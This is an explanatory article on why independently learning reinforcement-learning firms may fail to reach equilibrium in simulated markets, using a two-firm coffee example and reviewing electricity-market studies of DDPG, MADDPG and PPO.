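# Why deep reinforcement-learning agents that learn at the same time can destabilise markets with elastic demand

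## Markets in which the firms are learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that have earned the highest rewards. In a simulated market, such a program can act as a firm that chooses prices or quantities and receives its profit as the reward. When several of these firms learn in the same market at the same time, which is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, the profit from any price depends on what the other firms are trying.

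Many papers warn that simultaneous learning may never settle. This is more of a concern when demand is elastic, meaning that a one per cent rise in price reduces sales by more than one per cent, because a firm can then lose many sales by trying a bad price. However, experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that one of the standard learning methods moved towards the price that economic theory predicts for competing firms.

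Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing software for decades. It has recently become much more common and more sophisticated, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), an article from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Most of this software probably does not learn by trial and error. *Collusion in Algorithmic Pricing* (Löfström, Ralsmark and Johansson, 2021) cites a Norwegian survey in which 20 per cent of firms had algorithms that changed prices automatically, but only a limited number described theirs as self-learning. The survey dates from 2021, and the share may well be higher now. Most evidence about algorithms that learn at the same time comes from simulations.

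Competition authorities follow these simulations to learn whether separate algorithms can arrive at high prices without an agreement between their owners. The Swedish authority commissioned the experiments by Löfström and colleagues for that reason. The CMA describes the research as young and lacking an overall consensus.

Electricity researchers use learning algorithms for a different purpose, to test market rules before they are adopted. *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the aim as finding out how a bidder would realistically act under a given set of rules. In *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*, Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2025) had learning generation companies decide what to build in a stylised version of the Italian power system. They searched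 widely for training settings that gave results consistent with competitive behaviour. That is reasonable for comparing market rules, but it makes the finished model weak evidence that such learners settle without such tuning.

Macroeconomists run larger simulations with learning agents. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates 100 people who work and shop, 10 firms and a government that sets taxes, all of them learning. The firms set prices and wages themselves, and the simulation rations any product that runs short, whereas textbook models usually assume that prices adjust until supply equals demand. *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin and colleagues, 2024) puts learning firms into an existing model of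 an economy whose other firms follow fixed rules. The learning firms always raised total output, but they made the economy more stable only when the researchers forced them to behave as perfect competitors.

### A market with two firms

Two firms are enough to show the economics. Suppose that they sell similar but not identical products, such as two brands of coffee, and that each unit costs 1 to make. If firm *i* charges p_i and its rival charges p_j, firm *i* sells

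q_i = 10 − 2p_i + p_j

units, or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. Raising its own price by 1 costs a firm two units of sales. A rise of 1 in the rival's price brings it one extra unit, and economists call this the cross-price effect.

In price competition, or Bertrand competition, the firms choose prices at the same moment and buyers then decide how much to buy from each. Firm *i* earns its margin times its sales:

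profit_i = (p_i − 1)(10 − 2p_i + p_j)

The price that earns the most, given the rival's price, is the firm's best response. To find it, take the slope of profit with respect to p_i, which is 12 − 4p_i + p_j, and set it to zero:

p_i = 3 + p_j/4

So if the rival charges 4, the firm's best response is to charge 4, and if the rival charges 8, it is to charge 5. When the rival raises its price, the firm should raise its own by only a quarter as much.

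A Nash equilibrium is a set of prices at which every firm is playing its best response, so none can gain by changing its price alone. With two identical firms, the price must satisfy p = 3 + p/4, which gives p = 4. Each firm then sells 6 units and earns 18. If one firm alone cut its price to 3, it would sell 8 units at a margin of 2 and earn 16. If it instead raised its price to 5, it would sell 4 units at a margin of 4 and also earn 16.

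Both firms would earn more at a higher price if they could keep to it. When both charge *p*, each sells 10 − *p* units and earns (*p* − 1)(10 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 5.5. This is the joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Each firm then sells 4.5 units and earns 20.25. But a firm's best response to a rival charging 5.5 is to charge 4.375, which would raise its own profit to about 22.78 and reduce its rival's to about 15.19. Charging 5.5 is therefore not an equilibrium of a single round.

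The difference between 22.78 and 20.25 is an optimality deficit, which is the profit a firm forgoes by not playing its best response to what its rivals are currently doing. In this market, as long as the firm is making sales, the deficit equals twice the square of the distance between its price and its best response, so small errors lose very little profit. A firm that is 0.1 away from its best price loses 0.02 out of a profit of about 18, and a learner will have trouble detecting that loss if its profits fluctuate by more.

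In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce rather than what to charge, and prices then move until buyers take everything. If the two coffee firms competed in this way, each would produce 5.4 units in equilibrium and the price would be 4.6, somewhat above the Bertrand price. A simulated price of 4.6 is therefore correct under Cournot rules but an error under Bertrand rules. Some studies use the Cournot benchmark within the simulation itself. An, Xu and Zhu, for example, simulate two learning firms that choose quantities of an identical product, and an antitrust authority that suspects collusion when both firms fall short of the Cournot quantity by more than a set threshold.

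"Elastic" can describe either one firm's demand or the whole market's. Own-price elasticity is the percentage fall in a firm's sales when it alone raises its price by one per cent. At the Nash price, one per cent is 0.04. A coffee firm that makes this increase alone loses 0.08 of its 6 units, or 1.33 per cent, so its own-price elasticity is 1.33. Market elasticity is the percentage fall in total sales when all firms raise their prices by one per cent. If both coffee firms raise their prices by 0.04, each loses 0.04 of its 6 units, so the market elasticity is 0.67. Each firm therefore faces elastic demand even though market demand is inelastic, because half the sales a firm loses by raising its price alone go to its rival.

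| Both firms at | Price | Sales each | Profit each | Own-price elasticity | Market elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in prices | 4 | 6 | 18 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Nash equilibrium in quantities | 4.6 | 5.4 | 19.44 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Joint monopoly | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 2.44 | 1.22 |

With a straight-line demand curve like this one, elasticity rises with the price, and market demand becomes elastic once both firms charge more than 5. A price-setting firm at its best response always faces elastic demand, provided that production costs something. If demand were not elastic, the firm could raise its price, take in at least as much money and make fewer units. Elastic demand at the level of the firm is therefore normal under price competition, and the claim that elastic demand destabilises learning is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the firm's demand or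 the market's.

### How a simulated firm learns

A learning firm cannot do any of this arithmetic because it does not know the demand formula. It has only its own record of the prices it charged and what it earned.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. In each round, the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, then takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. A value function is the agent's estimate of the total reward to expect from a state or an action, with later rewards usually counting for less. In a pricing simulation, the state may be empty or hold some market history. The firms in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026), for instance, see every firm's price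 for a fixed number of past rounds.

An agent that always took the action with the best estimate could get stuck on a mediocre one because it had never tried the others. So it explores, sometimes taking an action to learn about it rather than because it looks best. In a common scheme, the agent usually charges the price with the best estimate but, with a small probability, picks a price at random.

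Q-learning is the simplest of the relevant methods. It keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state and corrects an entry every time the agent tries that action in that state. Suppose a coffee firm estimates that charging 5 will earn it a profit of 10. It charges 5 while its rival charges 4, and it earns 16. The difference between the observed and predicted reward, 6, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The firm then adds a fraction of this error to its estimate. This fraction is called the learning rate, and if it is 0.1, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.6. If today's price affects tomorrow's state, the algorithm also adds its estimate of the best future reward to the observed reward before computing the error.

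Tables soon become unwieldy. If each coffee firm chooses among the 91 prices from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and its state is the two prices from the previous round, its table has 8,281 states and more than 750,000 entries. What the firm learns about charging 4.0 has no effect on its estimate for 4.1. "Deep" reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights that computes the estimate or the action from the state. Each correction then also changes the estimates for similar situations, so the firm can learn from few trials, but a mistaken correction spreads to those estimates too.

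Three deep reinforcement-learning methods recur in market simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives their history and mathematics.

- DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a network in place of the table. It trains on random draws from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and takes its predictions of later reward from a second copy of the network that changes only at intervals.
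- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits actions on a continuous scale, such as a price to the penny. One network, the actor, outputs the price; another, the critic, predicts the reward to be expected from it, and training moves the actor's price in the direction that the critic rates higher.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has an actor that outputs probabilities over actions and makes those that did better than expected more likely. It limits how far the policy moves in one update: beyond a set proportion, 10 or 20 per cent in the simulations of Curry and colleagues, a further change in an action's probability brings no extra credit.

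DQN and DDPG reuse old experience from the buffer, while PPO learns from rounds it has just played under its current policy and then discards them.

All of these methods were first developed for a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. The simplest way to use them in a market is to give each firm its own copy and let it treat the other firms as part of its environment. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) calls such agents independent learners. Each firm's environment changes as its rivals learn, so a price of 5 that earned 16 against a rival at 4 will earn 22 if the rival moves to 5.5. The usual proofs of convergence do not cover this case. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often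 perform acceptably in practice.

### Four outcomes that share the name "instability"

"Fail to converge" can mean several things, and the literature is imprecise about which. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), on local energy markets, attributes "learning instability, oscillations, and convergence to suboptimal Nash equilibria" to a single cause. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and power companies, states that rivals' changing behaviour prevents convergence to a local optimum, which leaves open whether prices would oscillate or settle at the wrong level. These failures look different in the data, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

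Divergence, the most literal kind of instability, means that some quantity grows without limit. That quantity may be the price, though most simulations limit prices to a range, so a firm whose price would diverge instead stays at the top or bottom of that range. It may also be a number inside the learner, such as a predicted profit far higher than the market could yield. Rawat recounts the classic example, a six-state problem built in 1995 by the computer scientist Leemon Baird, in which a Q-learner's weights grew forever. Baird's problem had only one agent, so if a firm's estimates diverge in a market simulation, simultaneous learning may be the cause, but isn't necessarily.

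In cycling, prices stay within bounds but never settle. They may repeat a regular pattern or be chaotic, in which case the path never repeats and two runs that start almost identically soon become very different. Average prices can hide both kinds of cycling. If the coffee firms move together between 3 in one round and 5 in the next, their average price is 4, exactly the Nash price, so a chart of long-run average prices would make the market look stable. Their profits alternate between 14 and 20, averaging 17, compared with 18 at the steady equilibrium.

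Prices can also be steady while nobody buys anything. If both coffee firms have drifted up to 12, neither sells anything. A firm that tries 11.5 still sells nothing, because with its rival at 12 it makes sales only below 11. Small price changes all leave its sales at zero, so the firm can't tell from them whether to raise or lower its price. Curry and colleagues describe the same problem in their own model, where a firm can get stuck with extremely high prices and no production once consumers stop buying. They gave some versions of the model an export market whose buyers do not respond to price, partly so that firms would not face demand that low. They also report that ordinary independent training often produced only trivial behaviour, and that an earlier simulation by other researchers could collapse to no production or consumption with only a few learners and plain Q-tables, which shows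 that trade can collapse without neural networks.

The hardest failure to see is a market that settles, with healthy sales, on a price that is not an equilibrium. Suppose that both coffee firms stop at a price of 3, where each sells 7 units, and that the training curves are flat. Either firm could still raise its profit from 14 to about 15.1 by moving alone to 3.75. Rawat writes that reinforcement learning can settle on poor policies "without diagnostic indication", so flat curves are weak evidence of equilibrium. The natural check is to freeze every firm but one, train that one further and see whether it finds a better price. Curry and colleagues tested their final policies in roughly this way, one type of agent at a time. An improvement shows that the market was not at equilibrium, but failure to find one may only mean that the extra training was not good enough.

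*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* uses the phrase "suboptimal Nash equilibrium" for a different problem. In such an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, although another equilibrium would be better for them. The coffee market has only one equilibrium for a single round, so this problem can arise there only if firms base their prices on past prices. If they do, a steady price above 4 may be collusion sustained by the threat of a price war rather than a learning error.

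## How one firm's learning changes what is best for the others

When a coffee firm's rival is also learning, the best response the firm is trying to find keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that the rewards or next states that follow a given action change over time. Here the other firms' learning causes it, since the demand formula and the production cost never change.

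### Markov games

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Under the Markov assumption, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A Markov game extends the model to several agents. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states *s*, a transition function T, and a set of actions and a reward function r_i for each agent. Both r_i and T depend on all the agents' actions. In the coffee market, the agents are the two firms, the actions are their prices, and r_i is the profit formula.

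Agent *i* controls only its own action, a_i. The other agents choose the remaining actions, a_−i, according to their policies, π_−i. The reward that agent *i* can expect from an action is therefore an average over what its rivals might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it:

R_i(s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) × r_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

where the sum runs over all the combinations of actions open to the rivals. The chance of reaching a next state *s′* is an average of the same kind:

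P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) × T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i)

While the rivals' policies stay fixed, R_i and P_i are also fixed, and agent *i* faces an ordinary Markov decision process. When a rival updates its policy, the weights in both sums change, so agent *i* faces a new decision problem with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions.

Suppose that the rival coffee firm has been charging 5.5 and drops to 4. These are the profits that the first firm would earn from three of its possible prices:

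| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 5.5 | Profit if the rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.50 | 18.00 |
| 4.375 | 22.78 | 17.72 |
| 5 | 22.00 | 16.00 |

When the rival cuts its price from 5.5 to 4, the value of charging 4 falls from 22.5 to 18, and the best response falls from 4.375 to 4. If the rival instead picks 5.5 or 4 by coin toss each round, the value of charging 4 is the average, 20.25, and the best response is about 4.19.

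Transitions change in the same way. If the state is the pair of prices from the previous round, a firm that charges 4 against a rival that charges 4 stays in the state (4, 4). Once the rival learns to charge 3 in that state, the same action leads to (4, 3).

### What goes wrong in the convergence proof

A single agent using tabular Q-learning will provably find the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state, its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the rewards and next states that follow an action come from a fixed distribution. Independent learners can satisfy the first two conditions, but the third fails whenever a rival's policy changes.

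The proof assumes a fixed distribution because each entry in the table is an average of past rewards. Random errors cancel out as the average grows longer, but if the true mean changes, a longer average takes longer to adjust. For example, suppose a coffee firm estimates the profit from each price by averaging all the profits it has earned at that price. After it has charged 4 a thousand times against a rival charging 5.5, its estimate for that price is 22.5. If the rival then drops to 4, the firm must charge 4 another 44,000 times before its estimate comes within 0.1 of the new value, 18. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it needs only 37 tries, but the guarantee no longer holds because the estimates keep fluctuating whenever profits are noisy.

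The bigger difficulty is that the firm updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. Suppose the rival raises its price from 4 to 5.5 while the firm is charging 4. The firm's estimate for 4 soon climbs to 22.5. Its estimate for 4.375 stays at 17.72, although that price would now earn 22.78. With a learning rate of 0.1, the firm has to try 4.375 28 times before the estimate overtakes 22.5. If it explores in one round out of 20 and picks at random among 91 prices, it tries any particular price about once in 1,820 rounds. The 28 tries would therefore take about 51,000 rounds, and the rival would have to keep charging 5.5 throughout.

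A rival does less harm by cutting its price than by raising it. If it drops from 5.5 to 4, the firm's old estimates for prices it hasn't tried recently are too high, so the firm switches to those prices, earns less than predicted and corrects the estimates. When the rival raises its price, the old estimates are too low, and the firm may not try those prices again to correct them.

Papoudakis and colleagues attribute non-stationarity to a failure of the Markov assumption. The rival's next price depends on what the rival has learned, which depends on every price both firms have charged so far. Two rounds with the same visible state and the same action can therefore have different consequences. Adding the rival's table to the state would restore the assumption, because the two learners together do form a Markov process. But a firm cannot see its rival's table, and even in the coffee market that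 table is far too large to include.

An independent learner also ignores its own influence on what the rival learns. In this market, that barely reduces its profit. If the rival always ended up at its best response, a firm that accounted for its influence would charge about 4.21 instead of 4 and earn 18.08 instead of 18.

### One learner compared with several

*Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) compares an algorithm trained alone with the same algorithm trained alongside other learners. It uses a simplified day-ahead market, in which power stations offer electricity for the following day. Each configuration was run three times, with 100,000 market clearings per run. The agents explored during the first half of each run and kept learning in the second. Each clearing was a separate game with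 no memory of earlier ones, so only the rewards could be non-stationary.

They recorded each agent's TD error and its optimality deficit. Since a policy can involve chance, they define the deficit with expected profits:

λ_i = (highest expected profit available to *i* against π_−i) − (expected profit of *i*'s current policy against π_−i)

At a Nash equilibrium, every agent's deficit is zero. The TD error does not measure the deficit, because it covers only the actions an agent takes. Suppose that both coffee firms charge 5. Each predicts a profit of 20 and earns 20, so the TD error is zero. Either firm could earn 21.125 by cutting its price to 4.25, so its deficit is 1.125. But if it last tried 4.25 when its rival was charging 4, it estimates a profit of only 17.875 at that price and keeps charging 5. A TD error near zero together with a positive deficit therefore means that learning has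 stopped at prices that are not a Nash equilibrium.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues found this combination in their first experiment, which used tabular Q-learning. Each firm had a capacity of 50 MW and a cost of $20 per MWh, and chose how much to offer and at what minimum price. A single learner ended with almost no TD error or deficit. Three learners also ended with almost no TD error, but their deficit was clearly positive. In another version, the firms' capacities and costs varied and each firm saw only its own. The three learners then had a substantial TD error as well, as expected when profits depend on things an agent cannot observe. The paper shows these results in bar charts without stating the values.

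The published figures suggest that each firm's best action stayed the same whatever its rivals did, so this result may not show that simultaneous learning moved the best response faster than the firms could follow. The paper gives one demand curve, P = 500 − 2Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the total quantity in megawatts. The three firms can offer at most 150 MW between them, and at that quantity the price is $200. In the version without hidden information, no firm could ask for more than $200, so the market always took everything on offer and the firms' minimum prices had no effect. Only the quantities mattered, and each firm could offer 25, 37.5 or 50 MW. If that demand curve applied here, offering all 50 MW was always the best action. Against two rivals at full capacity, it earned $9,000, compared with $7,687.50 for offering 37.5 MW.

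The learners in that market missed the best response even though it never changed. Outdated estimates can explain this. Suppose that all three firms offer 37.5 MW, so that the price is $275 and each earns $9,562.50. One firm could earn $11,500 by offering 50 MW. But if its estimates for 50 MW date from rounds in which both rivals were also offering 50 MW, those estimates are $9,000, and the firm does not switch. The learning rate of 0.99 would have made such errors more likely. If the term has its usual meaning, each estimate was almost entirely the last profit that the firm had earned from that action, and so depended on what the rivals did in that round. A lower rate would have averaged over many rounds and might have given a much smaller deficit. The failure still results from rivals changing their actions, but the high learning rate makes the experiment weak evidence about tabular learners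 in general.

### The same comparison with neural networks

The second experiment used DDPG, in which an actor outputs a price and a critic predicts the reward. The cost was now $40 per MWh, and demand was again P = 500 − 2Q. The firms chose only prices, on a continuous scale, and the cheaper firm served the whole market. A monopolist in this market would charge $270, sell 115 MW and earn $26,450. With two identical firms, competition should push the price down to cost and profits to zero.

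This market is much harsher than the one for coffee. A firm that charges $250 while its rival charges $270 earns $26,250. If the rival drops its price to $200, the firm earns nothing at $250. A firm's best response is to charge slightly less than its rival, so its best price changes by a dollar for each dollar the rival's price changes, compared with 25 cents in the coffee market.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues ran four cases:

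- One DDPG firm had the market to itself. It ended with a critic error and an optimality deficit near zero.
- One DDPG firm faced a rival that always charged its cost. Both measures were again near zero.
- Two DDPG firms learned at the same time, and both measures were clearly higher.
- Two firms learned with MADDPG, a version of DDPG in which the critic also receives the rival's action. Both measures were much lower than for the two DDPG firms.

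The monopoly case shows that the algorithm worked, since it had to find one price on a wide scale. The case with the fixed rival is much weaker evidence than it seems. Against a rival that charges $40, a firm can earn at most zero, and it earns zero at every price from $40 upwards, so even a firm that charged $400 would have no deficit. The experiment therefore lacks a demanding test of DDPG against a rival whose price is fixed.

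In *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) trained a single generator against a rival whose offers never changed, in a market where they could calculate the highest possible profit. Each bid consisted of ten blocks of electricity with rising prices. When they used a new way of turning the network's output into a valid bid, DDPG's profit ended 3.5 per cent below the maximum and PPO's a little over 3 per cent below. So both methods can come close to a best response when the rival's offers are fixed.

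The same experiments show that a firm can settle on a bad strategy with no other learner present. Xu and colleagues also trained PPO with three common ways of forcing the prices into rising order, such as sorting them. The generator's profits rose quickly but levelled off 31 to 33 per cent below the maximum. Sorting turns many network outputs into the same bid, which distorts the signal the network learns from. A positive deficit therefore does not prove non-stationarity by itself. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues have a stronger case because their DDPG monopolist succeeded, although finding a single monopoly price is easier than keeping just below a rival's price.

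In a third experiment, each firm chose both a price and a quantity of up to 200 MW. Demand is 230 MW when price equals cost, so neither firm could serve the whole market at that price. Two DDPG firms ended with a larger critic error and higher profits than two MADDPG firms. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues warn that a market designer who saw only the DDPG result would overestimate how far firms could exploit the rules. The same mistake is possible with the two coffee firms stuck at a price of 5. A real firm in their position could raise its profit by undercutting, so the high price may be due more to the learning algorithm than to the market. But a regulator who saw each firm earning 20, 11 per cent more than at the Nash equilibrium, might conclude that the market needs a price cap.

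The warning is sound, but this experiment does not establish that the DDPG profits were the wrong ones. The researchers judged the best response too complicated to calculate, so they reported profits instead of deficits. Lower profits under MADDPG would be expected if its firms were closer to equilibrium, but also if they had settled on prices that were too low.

### What a centralised critic changes

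In multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG), each firm has its own actor, which sets the price using only that firm's information, and a centralised critic, which receives every firm's action and is needed only during training. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) had already applied the method to a market of this kind, which they modelled as a Markov game, in *Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Day-ahead Electricity Market Bidding*.

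In the single-round market, the two critics differ only in their input. Training adjusts each one to minimise the average squared difference between its prediction, Q, and the profit:

DDPG: average of [r_i(a_i, a_−i) − Q_i(a_i)]²

MADDPG: average of [r_i(a_i, a_−i) − Q_i(a_i, a_−i)]²

In the earlier example, a coffee firm charges 4 while its rival tosses a coin between 5.5 and 4, so the firm's profit is either 22.5 or 18. The best prediction a DDPG critic can make is 20.25, which is wrong by 2.25 every time. A MADDPG critic can predict the profit correctly in both cases. Its predictions remain correct when the rival changes its habits, because a given pair of prices always produces the same profit. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that centralised critics should stabilise training because the environment is therefore stationary for the critic.

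Comparing critic errors automatically favours MADDPG, because as long as the rival's prices vary, even a perfect DDPG critic has some error, while a perfect MADDPG critic has none. The optimality deficit is the fairer measure, and MADDPG also did better on it in the price-only market.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues support the experiment with two theorems about tables. The first shows that if the overall error of a table never grows, it converges to some constant, which need not be zero. The second covers a table with one entry for each pair of actions, and has three conditions:

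- When a pair of actions occurs, the firm changes only the entry for that pair.
- Each such change shrinks the error in that entry by at least a fixed proportion.
- Every pair whose entry is still wrong keeps occurring with a probability above zero.

If every pair of actions keeps coming up, every entry converges to the true reward with probability one. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry's error shrinks by 10 per cent each time its pair occurs, so about half a per cent of the error remains after 50 occurrences. But an independent learner's table has only one entry for each of its own actions, and the reward for an action also depends on what the rival does, so an update can move an entry away from the action's current mean reward.

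The theorem is correct, but it concerns the values and not the prices, so it does not support the claim by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues that centralised training guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Even with a complete and accurate table, a firm has to choose a price without seeing what its rival will choose, and its best price still depends on the rival's. According to its table, the best price is 4.375 if the rival charges 5.5, and 4 if the rival charges 4.

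Accurate values don't guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, both players know the exact payoff from every pair of moves. But if each responds to the move that the other has favoured so far, one turns to scissors against paper, the other turns to rock, and so on. Papoudakis and colleagues use this game to illustrate how agents can enter an "endless cycle" of adapting to each other. To show that prices reach an equilibrium, one also needs a result about how the firms change their prices in response to the values.

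The theorems also do not support the paper's description of a centralised value function as necessary for convergence. They give sufficient conditions, so an independent learner that fails to meet them may still converge for some other reason. The theorems apply only to values stored in tables, so they do not cover the MADDPG experiments, which use neural networks. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues say that proofs for neural networks are impractical. The third condition also requires the firms to keep exploring as long as any table entry is wrong, but the simulated firms stopped exploring halfway through each run.

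Their last experiment shows that the theorems leave much unresolved. They added the market designer as another MADDPG agent, which set a price cap while one, three or five firms chose quantities. The designer's reward was a weighted sum of the benefits to consumers and producers. As the weight on consumers rose, the price fell towards cost, as theory predicts. But the results varied substantially between configurations, and the researchers write that practical use would depend on making the learning more stable.

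*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that centralised and independent critics push the policy in the same direction on average, if both are accurate and each is given the agents' full histories of observations. For example, when the coffee firm charges 4, raising its price slightly adds profit at a rate of 1.5 if its rival charges 5.5, and at a rate of zero if its rival charges 4. An accurate independent critic gives the average, 0.75, in every round, while a centralised critic gives 1.5 in some rounds and zero in others, so its push is more variable.

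Lyu and colleagues conclude that learning values stably and learning policies stably are separate issues. In their experiments, the critics performed similarly on most tasks, and independent critics did better where steady policies mattered. Their proofs and experiments cover teams that share one reward, whereas firms compete. But the averaging argument doesn't depend on a shared reward, so it should also apply to the coffee market.

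If accurate DDPG and MADDPG critics change a firm's policy in the same way on average, MADDPG most likely did better in the electricity market because the DDPG critics were inaccurate. They trained on stored profits from up to 25,000 past clearings, when the rival was behaving differently. MADDPG's centralised critic can still learn from such data because each profit is stored with the rival's action. If so, MADDPG corrects the firm's estimate of its current problem but does not stop that problem from changing as the rival learns.

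### Testing a market against its best responses

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues could calculate the optimality deficit because their markets were simple. Nobody has a formula for the best response in a realistic market, so Xu and colleagues estimated it by retraining one generator at a time while holding its rivals' strategies fixed, much as Curry and colleagues had done. They switched off the rivals' exploration and compared each generator's new profit with its old profit under the same demand. They called the largest gain the exploitability of the outcome.

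Xu and colleagues applied the test to ten generators that had learned at the same time with PPO. The market ran on a standard 39-node test network, with limits on transmission lines and on how fast power stations could change their output. Prices and profits moved a great deal during the first 200 of 1,000 training episodes, then settled. One generator could raise its profit by 1.27 per cent through retraining, and three others by less than half a per cent each. The remaining six could gain nothing, so the average gain was about 0.2 per cent.

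These figures are lower limits. For all six generators with a recorded gain of zero, the retrained policy earned less than the one already in use. A true best response cannot earn less, because the firm could keep its current policy. In the worst case, retraining cut a generator's earnings by 2.7 per cent, from $143,990 to $140,142, so the search fell short of the best response by more than the largest gain it found for any generator. PPO had also ended about 3 per cent short of the maximum in the single-generator test. The market was probably within a few per cent of an equilibrium, which is still a good result for ten simultaneous learners, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 1.27 per cent.

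If the firms can remember past rounds, a large gain from retraining may reflect the threat of retaliation rather than failed learning. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) proposes a test for tacit collusion in which the firms switch, one after another, to their best short-term response. If the first firms to deviate gain initially but end up with less than before, the original outcome has one of the marks of tacit collusion. The agents of Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues had no information about earlier rounds and could not retaliate in this way, so a positive deficit in their markets indicates an error.

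### When the rivals settle

Non-stationarity may also end on its own, because it lasts only as long as some firm's policy keeps changing. If the rivals settle, each firm faces a fixed problem that ordinary Q-learning can solve. The generators in Xu and colleagues' study seem to have followed this pattern, with large changes early in training and small ones later.

Each firm's policy settles only if the others' do, so the argument so far is circular. Whether they all settle depends on how strongly each firm reacts. Suppose one coffee firm charges 5.5, and the two firms then take turns setting their exact best response to the other's price. The next prices are 4.375, 4.094, 4.023 and so on, each three-quarters closer to 4 than the last. Each firm's problem keeps changing, but by less each time, so the market converges. In rock, paper, scissors, each change leads to another just as large, so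 play never settles.

A firm can still choose the wrong price after its rivals' prices have settled. Unless it tries its other prices again, it will keep comparing its current profit with estimates made when rivals' prices were still changing. If it stops exploring too early, it may never correct those estimates. But while it explores, its trial prices change its rivals' profits and therefore their estimates.

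## What neural networks and stored experience add

When a rival changes its price, any independent learner's estimates can become outdated, whether it keeps them in a table or a network. Deep learners such as DQN and DDPG also keep training on rounds from long ago, and their networks spread errors to prices that the firm has never charged.

### One DDPG update with two learning firms

Suppose that both coffee firms use DDPG, and that neither takes earlier rounds into account when it sets its price. In each round, a firm's program goes through four steps:

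1. The actor outputs a price, and the program adds some random noise to it as exploration.
2. The program stores the price and the resulting profit in the firm's replay buffer.
3. It draws a batch of rounds at random from the buffer and adjusts the critic to bring its predictions closer to the stored profits.
4. It calculates whether a slightly higher price would raise or lower the critic's prediction, and moves the actor's price in the direction that raises it.

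Old rounds are good training data for a single learner in a fixed environment. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains that a critic trained one step at a time can use rounds generated by any policy. If a firm charged 5 and earned 16 against a rival that always charges 4, that record stays correct however the firm later changes its own policy. But if the rival changes its price, the record becomes outdated, and nothing in the buffer shows this.

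Suppose the rival charged 5.5 while the firm filled the first half of its buffer, then cut its price to 4 and kept it there. If the firm tried the same range of prices in both halves, its critic learns the average of the two profit curves. The actor then settles on a price of 4.19, where the critic predicts a profit of 20.32. The firm actually earns 17.93, which is 2.39 less than predicted but only 0.07 less than the 18 it would earn at its best response of 4.

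The error can be much larger if the firm's own price also changed between the two halves. If it charged its best response each time, 4.375 and then 4, its buffer links a price of 4.375 with a profit of 22.78, and a price of 4 with a profit of 18. Nearly all of this difference comes from the rival's price, but the critic's only input is the firm's own price. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 12.75, while the true slope of profit at 4.375 is now -1.5. If the actor follows the line up to a price of 5, the critic predicts a profit of 30.75, but the firm earns 16.

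The firm then stores the disappointing result, which helps to correct the critic. Exploration also adds other prices to the buffer, so the error would usually be smaller than in this example. Meanwhile, the rival has been learning from rounds in which the first firm charged 5. The rival's best response has risen from 4 to 4.25, and its buffer now holds rounds from both old and new conditions. In a market where all buyers go to the cheaper firm, the rival's best response shifts by almost the full amount of such an error.

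### How much old experience to keep

In *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021), Graf, Zobernig and colleagues varied the size of the buffer of past rounds from which two DDPG firms learned. The firms competed for a fixed quantity of demand, and in equilibrium both should charge their cost. With a buffer of 50,000 rounds, the fastest of ten runs needed more than 100,000 episodes to reach that price. The fastest run needed about 50,000 episodes with a buffer of 5,000 rounds, and about 20,000 with 500. Graf and colleagues attribute the delay to early rounds in which high prices had succeeded, which stay in a large buffer for longer.

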